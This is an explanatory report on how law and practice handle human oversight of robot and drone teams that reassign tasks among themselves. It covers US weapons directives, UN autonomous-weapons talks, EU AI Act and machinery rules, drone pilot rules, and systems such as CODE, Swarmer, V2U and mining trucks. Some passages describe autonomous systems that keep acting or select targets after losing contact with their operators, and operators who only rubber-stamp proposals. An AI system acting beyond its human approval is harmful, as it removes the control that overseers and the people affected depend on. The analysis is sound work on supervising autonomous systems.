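The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to make sure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon did not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

Under the clause, a weapon that lost its link could still act on its operator's earlier selection, which had no time limit. In the flood, C could have dropped its kit at 14:08 on an approval given at 14:00, but it could not have chosen another roof. A could also have taken over the delivery, because the clause restricted the choice of target but not which machine acted.

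The 2023 directive has no equivalent clause, but its definitions preserve much of the effect. A weapon that starts choosing its own targets when the link drops does not count as semi-autonomous, so it needs senior approval unless an exemption applies. The 2012 version also had a review route for autonomous weapons, so removing the clause may have changed less than it seems to. But the explicit rule for lost links gave engineers a behaviour they could test, and a requirement that is only implied by a definition is easier to overlook.

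Under the directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon, the operator must be able to end an engagement even if the weapon system fails. The directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure. Together, these passages suggest that a veto does not count as supervision if it depends on a working radio link. A designer could meet the requirement by having the weapon stop when it loses contact, though the directive doesn't prescribe this. The directive also states that reducing the risk of failure does not mean never engaging targets.

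### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on the military use of AI. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, it gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no replacement appears to have been published by late November. The 2023 text is therefore the latest known version, though it may soon be replaced.

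The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but it also directs the department to adopt systems that "respect the chain of command", according to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). A team could meet that condition with very different amounts of human control, since a commander who sets limits and one who approves every strike are both in the chain of command.

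The military has already changed its targeting doctrine. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unpublished revision, approved in April 2026, that envisages a move from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them "with human monitoring". In the terms used for the flood team, this would be a move from approval to veto at best, because someone who monitors may not be able to intervene in time. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may describe current practice, but the directive doesn't guarantee it, and according to the revised doctrine, future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

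Disagreement about terms makes such assurances hard to judge. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. For robot teams, a useful update would state whether "the system" means one machine or the whole team. If it means one machine, a selection a human made for C might not cover A.

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

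Governments have negotiated over lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026, the convention's group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not settle whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

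In its 2023 report, the same group had already agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and train its operators. A team that changes roles can keep to these limits if they apply to every robot, but the limits do not give a person a say over which robot acts.

At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross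 said the conference had missed an opportunity.

A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block what most others want. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed stricter limits and that the United States did not support binding rules either.

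General humanitarian law applies in the meantime. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These duties can matter when robots change roles, even though they weren't written for robot teams. If a commander has judged the expected harm from one machine and a less accurate one replaces it, that judgement may no longer hold.

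### EU rules for civil robots

The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 requires civil systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, override or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe stop. The organisation using the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

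Article 14's power to override a system's output could cover a single reassignment, since the software produces each allocation. That would make it the closest thing to a legal veto over role changes, but it doesn't specify how long the person must have to react or require the software to get approval before changing roles. Its duty to provide a safe halt fits the earlier argument for separate stop commands.

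Two conditions limit when Article 14 applies. First, the software must count as AI. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their output, and its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written entirely by people. An auction such as CBBA with hand-written scores might therefore fall outside the Act, while a neural network trained to make the same assignments would probably be covered, even though the difference hardly matters to an operator watching A replace C.

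The system must also be high-risk. The Act's list includes software that dispatches emergency services or prioritizes calls for help, so a robot team that decides who gets a kit first in a flood might qualify. The Act applies only indirectly, through later aviation rules, to AI that is a safety component of a drone under EU aviation law.

The National Law Review reported that an amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Rescue services therefore don't have to comply with Article 14 yet.

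Ground robots on a building site or in a factory come under the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and excludes aircraft and vessels. It provides for a "supervisory function" for autonomous mobile machines where relevant. The supervisor receives information remotely and can stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate when this function is inactive, which suggests that a lost connection to the supervisor should stop the work. The regulation separately requires that wireless failures not create a hazard.

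The supervisor's commands do not include choosing which robot does which job, but machines with varying levels of autonomy must stay within their defined task and movement space. A manufacturer could define the task as "carry pallets in hall 2" for a whole group, and the robots could then exchange pallets freely. A robot whose defined task is inspection only may not become a carrier when another breaks down. The manufacturer sets these limits in advance, and nobody on site needs to approve a reassignment within them.

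### How many drones may one person supervise?

Aviation rules make a person responsible for each aircraft. Under Part 107, the US rules for small drones, nobody may act as remote pilot for more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver, so three drones over the flood would need three pilots. Part 107 also forbids dropping an object in a way that creates an undue hazard to people or property.

Under the one-pilot rule, when the drones reassign the delivery from C to A, responsibility for it also passes to a different pilot. C's pilot may have studied the roof for several minutes, while A's pilot has only just heard about the drop. With a waiver, one pilot would be responsible for all three drones and would keep what they had learned about the roof, but the workload problem would return.

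Operators of drone light shows use waivers to put one person in charge of hundreds of aircraft, which follow choreography that people prepared and checked in advance. Such a waiver is therefore weak evidence that regulators would accept the same number of drones in a team that changes its plan during flight. In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed separate rules, known as Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Under these rules, a flight coordinator would oversee largely automated aircraft and step in when necessary.

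Part 107 also requires the pilot to make sure that the drone would pose no undue hazard if control failed for any reason. Whether hovering, returning or landing satisfies this rule can depend on the site, so the pilot has to choose the routine for each site. If C and A swap positions, the right routine may change too.

In the EU, a drone that drops anything cannot fly in the lightly regulated "open" category, so its operator would normally need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The EU drone rules define an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, so a team that reassigns all its own roles does not count as autonomous as long as its pilot can still take control. Public search-and-rescue flights generally fall under national law instead of these EU rules, so a fire brigade and a private charity could face different requirements when responding to the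 same flood.

| Rule | Role changes during the mission | The final act | Lost link |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Free within the approved design and limits | Appropriate human judgement over force | No specific clause; a weapon that cannot keep to its limits must stop or ask |
| 2012 version of the directive | The same | The same | Semi-autonomous weapons may engage only targets already selected |
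| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Override, if the allocation counts as the system's output | Override and a safe stop | No specific rule |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Only within the defined task and space | Remote stop or move to a safe position | No operation without the supervisory function |
| US Part 107 | No rule, but one pilot per aircraft without a waiver | No hazardous drops | No undue hazard if control fails |

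### What military systems leave to people

Evidence about military systems ranges from manufacturers' claims to combat reports, and even combat reports can leave the human role unclear. According to Anews, public information does not always show how much people were involved in individual attacks.

In 2018, DARPA's CODE programme flew a test mission in Arizona with up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft. A human commander gave them objectives, and the aircraft divided up the work and responded to changes. When the experimenters degraded or cut communications, the aircraft continued with their existing mission plan without live human direction.

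CODE showed that a team can keep reallocating work after it loses contact with its commander, but not that the commander would have agreed with the results. Some targets appeared only during the mission, so nobody could have selected them individually beforehand. In a real operation under the 2012 directive, then in force, a semi-autonomous weapon without a communications link would not have been allowed to attack such targets.

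Software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, has reportedly been used in combat. In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal cited a Ukrainian officer who said his unit had used the software more than 100 times. People chose the target and decided whether to attack, while the drones worked out among themselves which would act and when. The officer's team needed three people for a mission that would otherwise have taken nine. These figures come from a user of the system, and they don't show how often operators refused a proposed attack or whether they refused in time.

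According to the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, its Pasika system lets one pilot manage several drones. The drones fly to an area automatically, and the pilot then takes control of the one they need. Because the pilot does the reassigning, the plan cannot change without the pilot's knowledge, but the number of drones that can act at once depends on the number of pilots.

Less is certain about the Russian V2U. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that this attack drone can find and select targets on its own using onboard AI, and other Ukrainian accounts describe several flying together. All of these accounts come from Russia's opponent in the war. They also do not establish that V2Us divide roles among themselves, because drones flying in a group may each follow their own program. If the V2U can select targets as reported, an attack might continue after the drone loses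 its link to the operator.

L3Harris and Shield AI, two US defence companies, tested automated rerouting in 2026, but a new route does not by itself show that an aircraft has been reassigned. An aircraft can change its path and keep the same task, so the operator's earlier approval may still apply. If the detour makes the aircraft too late for its task and another takes over, the operator faces the same question as with A and C.

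The Pentagon, now also called the Department of War (DOW), wants one person to direct many kinds of vehicle at once, across several domains. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the department announced progress on software for this, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. Companies have competed since January for awards of up to $100 million. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, the competition includes live tests, and the department plans to publish the results after the competition ends.

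In the planned system, the operator would exercise control through goals and standing limits, stating the desired effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language for the software to turn into instructions for the vehicles. Safety depends on how the software interprets that language. "Stay away from the hospital" could mean 50 metres or 500, and any vehicle that took over the task would repeat the same error. The operator could catch the error if the software showed the limit on a map before the vehicles left.

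A programme officer says the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". The evaluators checked whether each entry reduced the operator's workload, but an operator who accepts every proposal without reading it also has little work, like the obedient operator in the MIT experiments. A better test would insert bad reassignments and count how many the operator stopped in time.

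### Rescue robots and mining trucks

At the 2021 final of DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, teams of robots searched tunnels and caves for objects such as mannequins that stood in for survivors. Only one person from each competing team could supervise the robots during a run. The team led by the Australian research agency CSIRO tied for the highest score and placed second on a tie-break.

In the competition, CSIRO's robots divided exploration tasks among themselves by a decentralised auction. The supervisor could mark areas as priorities and take direct control of a robot. Robots that lost contact kept exploring and delivered their data once back in range. The supervisor checked the robots' finds before reporting them to the judges. Reporting was the nearest equivalent to an irreversible step, because each team had a limited number of reports. The competition shows that this division of work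 is feasible with a handful of robots, but the stakes were lower than in a real rescue, where a wrong decision could kill someone.

Driverless mining trucks have been in routine use for much longer. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu put its first commercial fleet to work at a Chilean copper mine in 2008. Central software assigns trucks to loading and dumping points, and people supervise from a control room. If a truck loses communication, it stops.

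| System | What people decide | What the robots reallocate | When the link fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODE | Mission objectives | Work within the mission | Continue with the existing plan | Demonstration, mostly with simulated aircraft |
| Swarmer | Target and whether to attack | Which drone acts, and when | Unclear | Combat use reported by a user |
| Pasika | Which drone to take over | Nothing; the pilot does it | Unclear | Maker's description |
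| V2U | Unclear | Unclear | May still select a target | Reports from Ukraine |
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator | Goals, limits and priorities | Still under development | Unclear | Stated aims, tests in progress |
| CSIRO's underground team | Priorities and final reports | Exploration tasks | Explore, then return with data | Competition |
| Komatsu trucks | Work plan and exceptions | Nothing; a central computer does it | The truck stops | Routine use |

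Stopping works in a mine because a stationary truck on a closed site is usually safe, and another truck can move the ore later. CSIRO's robots couldn't stop when they lost contact underground, because they had to go beyond radio range to find anything. Of the drones over the flood, the searcher can also carry on without contact, but the carrier should keep its release mechanism locked until it receives the operator's approval.
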